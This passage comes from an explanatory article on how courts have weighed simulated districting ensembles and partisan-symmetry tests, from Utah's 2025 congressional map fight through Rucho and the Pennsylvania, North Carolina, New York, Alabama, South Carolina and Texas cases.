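| Mean–median test | Fails by 3.5 points | Passes |
| Efficiency gap | 1 point pro-Republican | 26 points pro-Republican |

The map that gives Democrats a seat fails both of the law's midpoint tests because it is scored as favouring Republicans, while the map that gives Republicans every seat passes both. Political scientists call this the Utah paradox. It arises because a heavily Democratic district pulls down the average Republican vote share, leaving the other three districts above it. Dividing the city among districts puts two on each side of the average.

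Proportionality leads to the opposite conclusion. Republicans' proportional share is about 2.5 seats, so the map that keeps the city together is off by about half a seat and the other map by about one and a half.

A map with a Democratic seat can pass the bias test if a second district is also slightly less Republican than the state. For example, a map with Republican shares of 49%, 61%, 68% and 70% passes, though its mean–median difference of 2.5 points is just over the limit.

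None of these midpoints depends on where people live. If the state's Democrats nearly all live in one city, most neutral maps may look like the first one, and the second would be an outlier. If they are spread across the state, a Republican sweep may be typical.

### An ensemble filtered by the partisan bias test

S.B. 1011 did require an ensemble, which could have supplied this missing information. The law measures how unusual a plan is by ranking its districts from the weakest to the strongest for one party. If v_k is the party's share in the district at rank k, and a_k is the average share at that rank across the ensemble, the plan's ranked marginal deviation is

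RMD = √[(1/n) Σ_k (v_k − a_k)²]

If the ensemble's averages were 45%, 67%, 68% and 68%, the map that divides the city would have an RMD of about 7.7 points. A map fails if its RMD is higher than that of 95% of the sampled plans. RMD doesn't show which party benefits, so a map can fail by being unusual in either party's favour.

The law also requires a second comparison using only the sampled plans that pass the partisan bias test. In the example, most plans that keep the city together would fail. The remaining plans would mainly divide the city, so a map that divides it would look much more normal.

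The experts in the lawsuit used four main ensembles, so Gibson could see how the filter affected each. Jowei Chen, who had also testified in the Pennsylvania case, produced 10,000 maps for the plaintiffs. Sean Trende, an elections analyst who drew Map C for the Legislature, produced a main set of 100,000 and also used an older set from the ALARM Project, a Harvard-affiliated group. Michael Barber, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, produced 50,000 for the defence.

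| Ensemble | Plans with a Democratic-leaning district | The same share after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | 99.9% | 45% (5 of 11 plans) |
| Trende | 60% | 16% |
| ALARM Project | 45% | 4% |
| Barber | About half | 6.5% |

Only 11 of Chen's 10,000 maps passed the partisan bias test. Barber testified that he had filtered ensembles before to enforce redistricting rules, such as limits on county splits, but never by a partisan measure. Unlike a filter for county splits, which makes an ensemble follow the law more closely, a filter for partisan bias builds one side's answer into the baseline.

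### The order of 10 November 2025

On 10 November 2025, Gibson blocked both S.B. 1011 and Map C. She relied mainly on Chen's ensemble, in which nearly every map had one Democratic-leaning district in northern Salt Lake County. In 95% of his maps, the least Republican district was between 42.6% and 45.5% Republican. Map C's least Republican district was 56.1% Republican, a higher share than in 99.97% of his maps. No Democrat would have carried any of Map C's districts in the 13 statewide elections that Barber examined.

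The plaintiffs offered two alternatives. Map 1 was one of Chen's simulated maps with small adjustments. Map 2 was a version of Map C with fewer city and county splits.

| | Map C | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share in the least Republican district | 56.1% | About 43% | About 47% |
| Partisan bias test | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Mean–median difference | 1.45 points | 5.82 points | 2.38 points |
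| Efficiency gap | 11.7% pro-Republican | 2.4% pro-Democratic | 0.8% pro-Democratic |
| RMD test with Chen's ensemble | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Map C and Map 1 closely match the two maps in the example. Map C does better on the midpoint tests in S.B. 1011, while Map 1 does better against the ensemble and on the efficiency gap.

The verdict depended on the choice of ensemble. Republicans almost never sweep in Chen's ensemble, but they sweep in about half of the maps in Barber's. Gibson accepted Chen's ensemble because she found that the other two experts' maps broke the rules in Proposition 4.

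Barber wrote that his program minimised county splits, but he had set it not to count Salt Lake County as a county. The program could therefore divide Salt Lake County freely, and 63.6% of his maps cut it into four. Fewer than 2% divided it into two, which is all that equal population requires. Barber said the exemption was intentional, and he acknowledged that he knew the county had Utah's only large concentration of Democratic voters.

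Trende had made the same exception for several counties, including Salt Lake. Nearly half the maps in his main ensemble also had at least one district in disconnected pieces, although his report described them all as contiguous.

These errors had a partisan effect. The more often Trende's maps split counties, the less likely they were to contain a Democratic-leaning district. When Chen kept only Trende's maps with four or fewer county divisions, Map C's least Republican district was an outlier among those too. Map C also failed the RMD test when Chen kept only Trende's more compact maps. These results are some of the best evidence in the case because they do not depend on Chen's own sampler.

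Another problem was that 41,629 of the 50,000 maps in Barber's ensemble were identical to at least one other, and one map appeared 113 times in a row. Sequential Monte Carlo normally copies maps as it runs, and Barber argued that the copies gave proper weight to maps that met the criteria well. But with only 14,668 different maps, the ensemble contained much less information than its size suggested. Trende testified that the population limit Barber had used was too tight for the software, which cannot split precincts.

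The defence also criticised Chen's ensemble. His program was not public, though he shared it with the other experts and none of them identified an error. Trende thought the maps were more compact than maps people would draw. Barber objected that the maps repeatedly included a district in northern Salt Lake County. Chen replied that this follows from the rules. Two cities in the south of the county extend into Utah County, so keeping cities whole tends to join southern Salt Lake County to Utah County.

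Trende's point is serious. Proposition 4 requires mapmakers to follow its criteria "to the greatest extent practicable", and Gibson read this strictly. If the law allowed a few more county splits, a proper ensemble would include more Republican sweeps, and Map C would look less extreme. It is hard to say how much less, but Map 2 gives an indication. The plaintiffs' mapmaker drew Map 2 by removing the unnecessary splits from Map C without looking at political data, which left about 85% of residents in the same districts. The least Republican district went from 56% to 47% Republican.

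Map 2 also shows the limits of an outlier test. It fails the RMD test, but Gibson found no sign of partisan favouritism in it. Map 1's pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because the map came from the ensemble that she used to judge it. Even if a neutral process generated the 10,000 maps, the plaintiffs could have picked whichever one suited them best.

Gibson did not rely on the ensemble alone. She noted that Trende had drawn Map C with each precinct's partisan lean displayed on his screen, although Proposition 4 forbids mapmakers to consider such data. She also quoted Barber, the Legislature's expert, whose ensemble she had rejected. He wrote that no single measure is perfect, especially in Utah, and advised comparing a map with a neutral ensemble on several suitable measures and weighing the results as a whole. The filter in S.B. 1011 would have distorted this kind of baseline.

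### The case for the Legislature's tests

The Legislature argued that it was only making Proposition 4 clear and workable. The proposition mentions partisan symmetry, and Gibson had ruled in August that legislators kept some discretion over which methods were best. Utah's constitution also gives the Legislature the job of drawing districts. Gibson answered that Proposition 4 refers to "measures" in the plural, as one kind of evidence among several, and that the Legislature could not use its discretion to defeat the ban on gerrymandering.

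Nobody can adjust a numerical rule after seeing the result, which is also the usual advantage of a midpoint. The experts' dispute over county lines shows why legislators might want such a rule. But the Legislature passed this one on the same day as Map C, after Trende had confirmed that every map he submitted passed the partisan bias test. The Legislature also exempted its own House and Senate districts, which would have failed, even though Trende had told legislators that the test was more useful for chambers with many districts.

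Jonathan Katz, a political scientist at Caltech and a leading authority on the partisan bias test, testified that it is the only valid measure of partisan symmetry. The example shows the appeal of symmetry as a principle. Under the map that divides the city, Republicans win all four seats with 62% of the vote. If Democrats had 62% and every district shifted equally, they would win all four as well, so the map is equally harsh on whichever party loses.

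The map that keeps the city together lacks this symmetry. Republicans win three seats with 62% of the vote, but Democrats would win four with the same share. The map therefore favours Democrats at 62%, but it favours Republicans at a tie. Anyone who thinks a fair map must treat the parties interchangeably has a reason to prefer the other map.

This is a problem because Democrats in Utah were nowhere near 62%, or even 50%. Katz and his co-authors had written that when a minority party's opponent is confident of a majority in the state, the promise of equal treatment if their fortunes change "seems empty" to the minority party. For such states they had suggested a different model that combines symmetry with protection for the minority party. Katz also agreed that he would not identify a gerrymander from one or two strict numerical cut-offs. Gibson gave Katz's testimony little weight, mainly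 because Katz had not studied how the tests work in Utah.

An ensemble shows what neutral rules usually produce, while symmetry measures whether a map treats the parties equally. The two tests can disagree because neutral rules may hardly ever produce a symmetrical map. Proposition 4 made the ensemble more relevant because it required mapmakers to follow neutral criteria and ignore partisan data. A state whose law required symmetry could reasonably reach the opposite verdict on the same two maps.

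### Utah in 2026

Utah used Map 1 for the 2026 election. Two of the state's Republican members of Congress and several others had sued in federal court to stop it but dropped the case, according to KSL's *Burgess Owens, Celeste Maloy dismiss their lawsuit over Utah's new congressional map*. In June, Ben McAdams won the Democratic nomination in the new left-leaning district, according to *McAdams win could give Utah lawmakers pause on reviving redistricting fight* (Higgins, 2026).

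A Republican-led attempt to repeal Proposition 4 failed. KSL's *Utah Supreme Court justice who signed Proposition 4 repeal petition will stay* reported on 4 December that the lawsuit was continuing. The Utah Supreme Court had not yet decided whether a new law could move such cases to panels of three judges. Gibson's order was a preliminary injunction, and Map 1 remains in force until the Legislature validly enacts another map or an appeals court orders otherwise.

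McAdams won his seat by 45 points, and Republicans won the other three. But Democrats did so well across the state that they might have won more seats under the Legislature's maps. Schott (2026) applied the precinct results for Congress to each of those maps in *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat*.

| Map | Democratic seats with votes from earlier elections | Democratic seats with the 2026 votes |
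|---|---|---|
| 2021 map | 0 | 2, both by about 3 points |
| Map C | 0 | 2, both by about 17 points |
| Map 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *How Utah's redistricting fight may have backfired on Democrats*, Roth (2026) also looked at precinct results and suggested that the new map may have spared Republicans a bigger loss.

Utah had a nearly tied statewide election a year after Gibson wrote that such ties do not occur there. The simple average of the four district margins in Schott's figures for Map 1 is a Democratic lead of 0.7 points. The seats also split as the partisan bias test implied, two–two under Map C and three–one for Republicans under Map 1.

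She had also doubted that a shift to a tie would be uniform. Between the earlier statewide elections and the 2026 congressional vote, the margin moved toward Democrats by about 31 points in McAdams's district and about 32 points across the state. This is only a rough check because it compares different kinds of races and people might have voted differently if other candidates had run in other districts.

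The result makes it harder to dismiss the partisan bias test as unrealistic. The scholars who developed the test limited it to places where each party has won a majority of votes or seats at least once in the past 20 years, and Utah may now qualify. But one close election does not show that ties will be common, and Map C would have given Democrats no seats in an ordinary year.

With votes like those of 2026, Map C would probably still be an outlier in Chen's ensemble, but in the Democrats' favour. Under the law's method of calculation, only 11 of Chen's 10,000 maps would split the seats equally in a tied election, and most of the others would give Republicans three.

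## How courts received ensembles in partisan gerrymandering cases

Gibson could judge Utah's map against an ensemble because Proposition 4 banned undue favouritism and listed the neutral criteria. The US Constitution has no such list and never mentions political parties. For decades, federal judges looked for a way to distinguish ordinary from excessive partisanship in districting, and experts eventually proposed ensembles. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in 2019, but several state courts accepted it.

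### The search for a standard

A federal court will not decide a claim if it has no legal standard for resolving it. A claim that a court can decide is called justiciable. In *Rucho*, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted its failure to find a standard for partisan gerrymandering. In 1986, a majority of the justices agreed that such claims were justiciable but could not agree on a test. In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), a challenge to Pennsylvania's congressional map, four justices wanted to stop looking for a standard and four dissented. Justice Anthony Kennedy voted against the challengers but wrote that a standard might emerge in another case, and that it would have to be "clear, manageable, and politically neutral".

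The main difficulty was measuring the degree of partisanship, because the Court had long accepted some partisanship in districting as legal. In a 2006 case from Texas, Justice Kennedy warned against striking down a map because of unfair results in "a hypothetical state of affairs". His objection applies to any test that imagines a tied election. Ensembles looked more promising because experts could use votes from real elections.

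In *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), a challenge to Wisconsin's State Assembly map, the U.S. Supreme Court also required voters who claim a map dilutes their votes to show that they live in a packed or cracked district. A statewide seat count cannot show this, but an expert can use an ensemble to check what kind of district a voter's home usually falls in. Jowei Chen had already examined how Pennsylvania's map affected each of the 18 voters who sued over it.

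### Pennsylvania's thirteen Republican seats

In 2012, Democrats won 50.8% of Pennsylvania's vote for Congress but only five of its 18 seats. The same five districts elected Democrats in 2014 and 2016. The League of Women Voters and 18 voters sued in state court, relying only on the state's constitution. Justice Todd's opinion in *League of Women Voters of PA v. Pennsylvania* (2018) describes the evidence.

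Chen's first set of 500 maps followed the state's traditional criteria, such as compactness and keeping counties and municipalities whole. His second set of 500 also protected 17 incumbents, regardless of party. He applied the votes from six statewide elections in 2008 and 2010 to every map. The official map had 13 Republican-leaning districts, but no map in either set had more than ten.

The official map also did worse on the neutral criteria. It split 28 counties, compared with 11 to 16 in the first set, and 68 municipalities, compared with 40 to 58. Protecting incumbents raised the range for municipalities to 50–66, still below the official map's 68. Chen also checked whether trying to create a district with a large Black population could explain the result. Of his 1,000 maps, 259 had a district at least as heavily Black as the official map's, and none of those 259 produced 13 Republican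 seats.

The trial judge, Kevin Brobson, found Chen credible but had reservations because courts had allowed legislatures some partisan intent and Chen's program had ignored communities of interest, areas whose residents share concerns that a single representative could speak for. Accounting for these communities is hard. According to McWhorter and colleagues, about half the states have a rule on them, but there is little agreement on how to define them or collect data about them.

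The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the map in January 2018 under a clause of the state constitution that requires elections to be "free and equal". Twelve days earlier, a panel of federal judges had voted two to one to reject a separate challenge to the same map under the federal Constitution.

The state court then adopted its own map. Political Wire (2018) quotes the analyst Nate Cohn, who applied the 2016 statewide results to the new map and found that Democrats arguably did better than in any of Chen's 500 simulations. Cohn added that it was less of an outlier than the old map. If the court had treated outlier status alone as proof of bias, it would have had to suspect its own map. The justices had instead told mapmakers to draw compact districts and avoid unnecessary splits, which the old map clearly failed to do.

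### The federal trial in North Carolina

The North Carolina case concerned the 2016 congressional map, which Republican leaders had openly designed to win 10 of 13 seats. At trial, Chen presented three sets of 1,000 maps, each set drawn using somewhat different criteria. All 3,000 gave Democrats at least one more seat than the official map, and 77% gave them three or four more. Jonathan Mattingly presented 24,518 maps, fewer than 0.7% of which gave Republicans 10 seats with the votes from 2016.

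The federal trial court asked whether the legislature mainly intended to weaken the other party's voters, whether the effect was likely to last, and whether a legitimate aim or the state's political geography could explain it. The ensembles helped answer all three questions because they showed what the same voters would usually get from a neutral process. The Wake County Superior Court's *Common Cause v. Lewis* (2019) quotes the federal judges' conclusion that the two analyses were evidence of both discriminatory intent and discriminatory effects. The federal judges struck down 12 of the 13 districts under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

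### Chief Justice Roberts's argument in *Rucho*

The Supreme Court heard the state's appeal together with a case about a Democratic map in Maryland. Mapmakers there needed to remove about 10,000 people from one Republican district to equalise populations. They moved roughly 360,000 voters out and 350,000 in, and a Democrat won the seat. In June 2019, the Court ruled 5–4 that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering.

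Chief Justice John Roberts did not question the statistics, and he called both maps "highly partisan, by any measure". But he argued that no legal rule establishes a violation from such a measurement.

Roberts first considered what makes a map fair. A fair map might have many competitive districts, but then a small statewide lead could win nearly every seat. It might give each party its share of safe seats, which requires deliberate packing. Or it might follow traditional criteria, even if these favour the party whose voters are more spread out. He wrote that choosing among these is a political decision and that the Constitution gives judges no basis for making it.

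Roberts then objected that an ensemble depends on criteria that differ between states and change over time, so the same map could be constitutional in one place and unconstitutional in another. Mapmakers also choose the criteria, and different choices would move the median map, the one in the middle when all the maps are ordered by partisan result. Even with an agreed baseline, a court would have to decide how far from the median is too far. Roberts asked whether 20%, 40% or 60% would be acceptable.

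He also doubted that judges could tell how long an advantage would last. Republicans held 12 of Pennsylvania's 19 congressional seats when the challenge in *Vieth* failed. Two years later, Democrats won 11 of the 19 under the same map.

### Justice Kagan's answer

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, argued that lower courts had already found a workable standard that did not let judges "rely on their own ideas of electoral fairness". In a post after the ruling, Duchin identified this standard as the ensemble method, or "extreme outlier approach", and wrote that many election lawyers were still confused about its logic.

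Kagan's baseline was the state's own geography and districting criteria, excluding partisan gain. A court would compare the official map with an ensemble built from these. She accepted that the baseline would vary from state to state and thought this was an advantage. A judge who uses the state's criteria does not need to decide how many competitive districts or safe seats there should be.

To answer how much is too much, she pointed to the 3,000 simulated maps, all less favourable to Republicans than the real one. She called North Carolina's map "an out-out-out-outlier", as quoted by the blog BDistricting. She argued that a court could strike down such a map without first deciding where to draw the line for milder cases.

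### Weighing the two opinions

Roberts was right that criteria can move the baseline. On the 4-by-4 grid described earlier, changing only the weights raised the chance of a majority sweep from 28% to 62%. But North Carolina's map was more favourable to Republicans than every map in all three of Chen's sets, so the result did not depend on which set was used. A court could require such agreement across sets before acting, though that would leave some gerrymanders in place.

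Kagan's baseline depends on a limited theory of fairness. North Carolina's official criteria for 2016 included a partisan split of ten seats to three. If the ensemble had also been required to meet this criterion, the official map would have looked ordinary. Kagan left out partisan aims because she thought pursuing them to this extent was wrong. Her method avoids deciding how many seats a party deserves, but it still needs a legal reason to exclude partisanship from the criteria.

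Both opinions tend to conflate the two parts of the threshold problem, how rare a map is among neutral maps and how many seats it changes. A map's rank among simulations measures only its rarity. For example, in Chen's later analysis of North Carolina's State Senate, the official map had 18 Democratic-leaning districts, while all 1,000 of his simulated maps had between 19 and 21. The official map was therefore more extreme than every simulated map, but it was only two seats below the most common result in a chamber of 50.

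When an official map is more skewed than every map in a large sample, the result also gives only an approximate upper limit on the share of neutral maps that are at least as skewed. If that share were 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 independent draws would contain no such maps about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). So if the sampler is sound, finding none is good evidence that the share is below about 0.3%, but it cannot show whether the share is one in 1,000 or one in a billion.

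A court could deal with both parts by setting a minimum rarity and a minimum number of seats. Any such numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is one that judges already use in redistricting. They generally presume that a state legislative map is lawful if its largest and smallest districts differ in population by less than 10%. Roberts would reply that this figure helps to enforce a right to an equally weighted vote, which the Court had already found in the Constitution, and that parties have no similar right. This is a better argument than the one about percentages, because if partisan districting is legal, measuring it more precisely does not make it illegal.

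He is also partly right about prediction. An expert needs a forecast to claim that a map's advantage will last, and Utah's 2026 results showed how far wrong such a forecast can be. But an expert can use an ensemble to show that a map changed the result of a past election without forecasting anything, because the same votes are applied to every map.

### *Common Cause v. Lewis*

Roberts noted that state constitutions and statutes could supply the standard he found missing. Less than ten weeks later, three judges of the Wake County Superior Court in North Carolina unanimously ruled that the maps for both chambers of the legislature were unconstitutional under the state constitution. The Harvard Law Review counts 28 districts that violated the state's guarantees of free elections, equal protection, and freedom of speech and assembly.

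Chen produced two sets of 1,000 maps for each chamber. To see whether the advantage would survive a change in public opinion, he recounted the seats after uniform shifts in the vote. He also used the 2016 race for attorney general, which was nearly tied. These are his results for the 120-seat House:

| Democratic share of the statewide vote | Democratic seats, official map | Democratic seats, simulated maps |
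|---|---|---|
| 47.9% | 42 | Most often 46 or 47, never fewer than 43 |
| 50.2% (attorney general) | 44 | 48 to 55, most often 52 |
| 52.4% | 48 | 60 or more in about a third of maps |
| 52.9% | 51 | 60 or more in nearly two-thirds of maps |

The gap grew as Democrats approached a majority. Mattingly found the same pattern with votes from 17 elections. With the votes from the 2008 US Senate race, in which Democrats won 54.3%, the official map gave Republicans 11 more House seats than expected and preserved their majority. Over 40% of his simulated maps would have given Democrats a supermajority, enough seats to override a governor's veto. This evidence partly addresses Roberts's doubts about prediction, because it covers many kinds of election instead of forecasting one.

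Mattingly reported about 10^108 simulated House maps, far more than any computer could draw one at a time. North Carolina's constitution limits how districts may cross county lines, so the state divides into groups of counties that mapmakers can treat separately. If an expert samples 1,000 arrangements in each of ten groups, they combine into 10^30 statewide maps. The precision of the results depends on how well the program sampled each group, not on the total number of maps.

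The judges said they trusted the ensembles because the simulations followed the criteria the legislature had adopted and accounted for where voters live. Chen found that geography gave Republicans a small advantage, so his baseline was not proportional representation. The judges also noted that three experts using different methods had reached the same conclusion. They had other evidence, including files in which the mapmaker, Thomas Hofeller, used past election results to maximise Republican seats, and no witness denied that the maps were intentional gerrymanders.

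The judgment contains at least one numerical error. It puts the probability that neutral rules would produce the Senate map's consistent Republican lean at 0.005%, then restates it as five in a million. But 0.005% is five in 100,000, so one of the figures is wrong by a factor of ten. The error could not have changed the outcome, but it shows that a very small probability can go unchecked in a trial.

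### North Carolina's reversal

After the 2020 census, the legislature drew new maps and the dispute returned as *Harper v. Hall*. In January 2022, a three-judge trial court accepted the ensemble evidence and found that the maps were extreme partisan outliers, but upheld them because it concluded that the state constitution gave courts no power to intervene. The North Carolina Supreme Court reversed the decision 4–3 the following month. It also suggested midpoint tests for replacement maps, such as a mean–median difference of 1% or less.

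That November, voters changed the court from a 4–3 Democratic majority to a 5–2 Republican one. The new court reheard the case and overturned the 2022 ruling in April 2023, by a vote of 5–2. It held that claims of partisan gerrymandering are not justiciable under the state constitution, for reasons much like those in *Rucho*. On its reading, even an extreme outlier would be legal, so the court did not need to find that the maps were ordinary.

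Neither this ruling nor *Rucho* therefore found that ensembles do not work. A court that rejects the statistics has to identify a fault in them, as Gibson did in Utah when she found that two experts' maps broke the state's districting rules. A better ensemble can fix a fault like that, but it cannot help when there is no law for the court to apply.

### A Democratic map in New York

In 2022, Republican voters used an ensemble to challenge the congressional map that New York's legislature had adopted. Democrats had drawn the map, and it favoured them in 22 of 26 districts. Voters had amended the state's constitution in 2014 to forbid districts drawn to favour a party, which the federal constitution does not forbid. Sean Trende, who later drew Map C for Utah's Legislature, compared the New York map with thousands of simulated ones and testified that it was an outlier in the Democrats' favour.

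New York's highest court struck down the map 4–3 in *Harkenrider v. Hochul*. It held that the legislature had bypassed the required procedure and drawn the congressional districts for a partisan purpose. The defence's experts had objected that simulations by Sean Trende, the challengers' expert, left out criteria in the state constitution, including communities of interest. In dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson thought the challengers had not proved a partisan purpose beyond a reasonable doubt. Trende also testified against Maryland's new Democratic congressional map, which a state judge threw out in March 2022.

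These cases are good evidence that the method is not tied to one party. They also show that experts can change how they use it. Trende used an ensemble to attack a map in New York and to defend one in Utah.

### Colorado's commission

Colorado used ensembles before anyone sued over its maps. In 2018, its voters put independent commissions in charge of drawing districts. Each commission has four Republicans, four Democrats and four unaffiliated members, and can adopt a map only with a supermajority that includes at least two unaffiliated members.

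McWhorter and colleagues report that Colorado's commission for state legislative districts hired mathematicians to build ensembles and evaluate its proposals as it worked. The commission later used their analysis to defend its maps before the state Supreme Court, which approved them in November 2021. A commission that learns early that a draft is an outlier can look for the cause and change the map, without anyone proving what the mapmakers intended. But if it keeps revising until the score looks typical, a typical score becomes weaker evidence that the process was neutral, because the map is no longer independent of the ensemble.

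## How courts received ensembles in race and voting rights cases

*Rucho* stopped federal judges from hearing complaints that a map favours a party, but they can still hear complaints about race. The two are hard to separate because in much of the country most Black voters support Democrats and most white voters support Republicans. A map drawn to defeat Democrats can therefore look almost the same as one drawn to weaken Black voters. An ensemble can help tell them apart only if its maps were generated under the right criteria, and between 2023 and 2026 the Supreme Court became steadily more demanding about those criteria.

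Voters can bring two main kinds of claim. A racial gerrymandering claim rests on the Constitution and requires voters to prove that race was the main reason a district's lines were drawn where they were. A vote dilution claim usually rests on Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids states from giving minority voters "less opportunity" than others to elect the candidates they prefer. Congress amended Section 2 in 1982 so that voters could win by showing that a map had this effect, without proving that the legislature intended it.

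### Alabama's race-blind median

*Allen v. Milligan* (2023) was a vote dilution case about Alabama's seven congressional districts, only one of which had a Black majority. The challengers showed that a mapmaker could draw two. Alabama answered that the law should not require more majority-Black districts than a race-blind process would produce. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court described Alabama's benchmark as the median or average number of majority-minority districts (those where a minority group makes up most of the voters) across millions of race-blind maps. Moon Duchin, who testified for the challengers, had generated two million such maps in earlier research, and none contained two majority-Black districts.

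The Court refused, 5–4, to make this the test. Chief Justice Roberts's main reason was legal. Liability under Section 2 depends on effects, and a process that ignores race can still leave Black voters with less opportunity than other voters.

He also doubted the simulations because Duchin's maps used the 2010 census instead of the 2020 one. Neither her maps nor the 30,000 by Kosuke Imai, one of the developers of sequential Monte Carlo, followed all of Alabama's guidelines, such as keeping communities of interest together. As in *Rucho*, he pointed out that different criteria would move the median. The Court also quoted a federal government brief that called the simulations complicated, expensive and available to only a few university researchers.

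Roberts added that Alabama has at least trillions of trillions of possible maps, so two million is hardly any, and nobody knows what the next million would show. This is his weakest argument, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size, not on how much is left unsampled. A poll of 1,000 people works about as well for a country as for a city. If the two million maps were independent draws, finding none with two majority-Black districts would make it unlikely that such maps are more common than about 1.5 in a million. Successive maps from a Markov chain resemble each other, so the true limit is looser. A longer run can tighten it but can't correct for a missing criterion.

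### What the South Carolina analysis left out

*Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024) was a racial gerrymandering case about District 1, around Charleston. The State said it had moved voters to make the district safer for Republicans. Duchin concluded that the map split Black voters among districts, but the Court gave her analysis no weight. Brown noted in *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025), a ruling in a later Texas case, that the justices objected because parts of her report ignored partisanship and core retention (keeping most of a district's existing residents together) and because she had assessed the whole map, although the claim concerned one district. They rejected Imai's race-blind simulations because he had not controlled for party preference.

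The objection about partisanship is sound. If a legislature removes Democrats from a district where many of the Democrats are Black, the district's Black population will fall whether or not anyone looked at race. The map will then be a racial outlier compared with an ensemble drawn without partisan aims. In *Rucho*, Justice Kagan had good reason to leave partisan aims out of the baseline, because the question was how much difference they made. In *Alexander*, the State offered partisanship as its innocent explanation, so an ensemble had to include partisan aims before anyone could use it to rule that explanation out.

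### Forty thousand Republican maps of Texas

Duchin got a chance to fix these faults in 2025, in a challenge to Texas's new congressional map. President Trump had pressed the state to redraw its 38 districts to create five more Republican seats, but the state's politicians hesitated. On 7 July the US Department of Justice sent Texas a letter objecting to the racial makeup of four districts. The department called them coalition districts, in which no single minority group has a majority but several together do. Two days later the governor cited the letter when he put redistricting on the legislature's agenda, and Texas enacted the new map in August. The challengers said the mapmakers had sorted voters by race, while Texas said they had looked only at politics.

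Duchin (2025), in *Report on Congressional Plan C2333*, grouped 26 of Texas's new districts into three clusters, one around Dallas and Fort Worth, one around Houston, and one around Austin and San Antonio. Her program redrew the districts inside each cluster hundreds of thousands of times. It favoured compact districts, whole municipalities, and plans that stayed close to the State's new districts. The last preference helped Texas because it pulled the ensemble toward the official map, which made that map look more typical.

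She then compared each plan with the official map and kept it only if Republicans won at least as many districts, Trump carried at least as many with the 2024 votes, and no more incumbents had to share a district. About 40,000 plans met these conditions. No step used racial data, so these plans show what race-blind Republican mapmakers might have drawn.

To compare the plans with the official map, Duchin ranked the districts in each plan from the smallest to the largest share of minority citizens of voting age. She drew a box plot of the shares at each rank. The box covers the middle half of the plans, with a line at the median, and thin lines called whiskers extend from the 1st percentile to the 99th. A dot marks the official map's district at the same rank. Around Dallas, for example, the district with the smallest minority share was between 34% and 37% minority in half of the plans, and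 between 26% and 41% in nearly all of them. In the official map, that district was about 30% minority, which is low but inside the whiskers.

If the official map were a random draw from the ensemble, each dot would have a 2% chance of falling outside its whiskers.

| Cluster | Districts | Dots expected outside the whiskers | Dots actually outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Dallas and Fort Worth | 8 | 0.16 | 1, with 2 more on the edge |
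| Austin and San Antonio | 8 | 0.16 | 0 |

In Houston, four districts had unusually few minority citizens and one had unusually many. That district was more than 80% minority in the official map, while the district of the same rank in the sampled plans was typically 60–70% minority. The five outliers are weaker evidence than five independent tests would be, because voters moved out of one district must go into another, but the Houston result is still hard to explain as chance.

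Jeffrey Brown, who wrote the ruling for a three-judge federal panel, overstated what the charts show. He wrote that when a dot is outside the whiskers, none of the sampled plans has a similar district. But the whiskers stop at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which leaves out about 400 of the 40,000 plans at each end. His statement is true of several official districts, which Duchin testified were beyond anything in her sample.

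### Fifty, fifty-five or sixty per cent

The State's lawyers argued that Duchin's partisan filter was too weak. In her main run, a district counted for Trump if he won the most votes there. In a stricter version, she tried to match the number of districts where Trump received over 55% of the two-party vote, and the official map was still an outlier. The State replied that Trump had won nearly 60% in many of the disputed districts, so 55% was also too low.

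The cut-off for Trump's vote share matters because it limits how large a district's minority share can be. Suppose 30% of a region's minority voters and 75% of its white voters support him. A district with a larger minority share would then tend to give him a smaller share of its vote.

| Trump's required share | Largest possible minority share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 56% |
| 55% | 44% |
| 60% | 33% |

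Raising the requirement by five points lowers the limit by 11. A partisan mapmaker would move the displaced voters into a district the Democrats are going to win anyway. A stricter filter would therefore push the ensemble toward the pattern Duchin found in Houston, with low minority shares in several districts and a very high share in another. Real voters vary more from place to place than in this calculation. The 55% run did not change her conclusion, but it cannot show what the result would have been at 60%.

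Brown gave two answers. First, Trump's share varied across the official districts, at 60.0% in District 27, 59.5% in District 9, 57.7% in District 32 and 54.6% in District 35. Second, the filter's 55% threshold was a minimum, so plans with 60% districts also passed. The second answer is incomplete, because plans with much narrower Republican wins passed too, and the box plots combine both kinds of plan.

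Brown's stronger point was that Texas could have tested its objection, but none of its experts wrote a rebuttal to Duchin's analysis. He also relied on the lack of a rebuttal when he rejected two other complaints. One was that her program protected incumbents and existing districts for both parties, while the mapmaker had protected only Republicans. The other was that ten of the incumbents on her list were no longer in Congress. A judge can reasonably prefer a tested finding to an untested objection, but the lack of a rebuttal does not show that the objection is wrong.

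The ensemble was only part of the evidence. Three former coalition districts now had single-race majorities of between 50.2% and 50.5%, and Brown doubted that a mapmaker who ignored race would have produced three majorities that narrow. The governor and several legislators had also praised the map for its new Hispanic-majority and Black-majority districts. On 18 November 2025, Brown and one colleague blocked the map.

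### Judge Smith's objections

In a scathing opinion, *Dissent from the Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*, the third judge, Smith, compared Duchin's filters with the rules that the mapmaker, Adam Kincaid, had described in court. Kincaid could not let a Republican incumbent's district fall below 60% Republican if it was already above that, or become less Republican if it was below. He made the new seats as favourable to Trump as he could while checking that Senator Ted Cruz would have carried them too.

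No single cut-off can reproduce these rules, so Smith was right that the ensemble did not model the stated process. A better ensemble could fix this, since a program can apply a separate minimum to each incumbent's district.

Smith also thought Duchin should have sampled the whole state. Kincaid had drawn all of Texas, starting in the northwest corner, and could have taken rural counties from outside Duchin's clusters. Confining the program to the clusters narrowed the range of possible districts and made outliers more likely. This complaint was hard to reconcile with *Alexander*, where the justices had criticised Duchin for looking at a whole state. Brown considered the clusters an improvement for that reason. Duchin reported trying nine different groupings of districts, with materially the same results. This makes it less likely that one boundary created the outliers, though every grouping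 still kept the program inside some boundary.

He also noted that racial gerrymandering claims proceed district by district, but the charts rank districts by minority share and do not name them. No one had told the court which dot represented which district.

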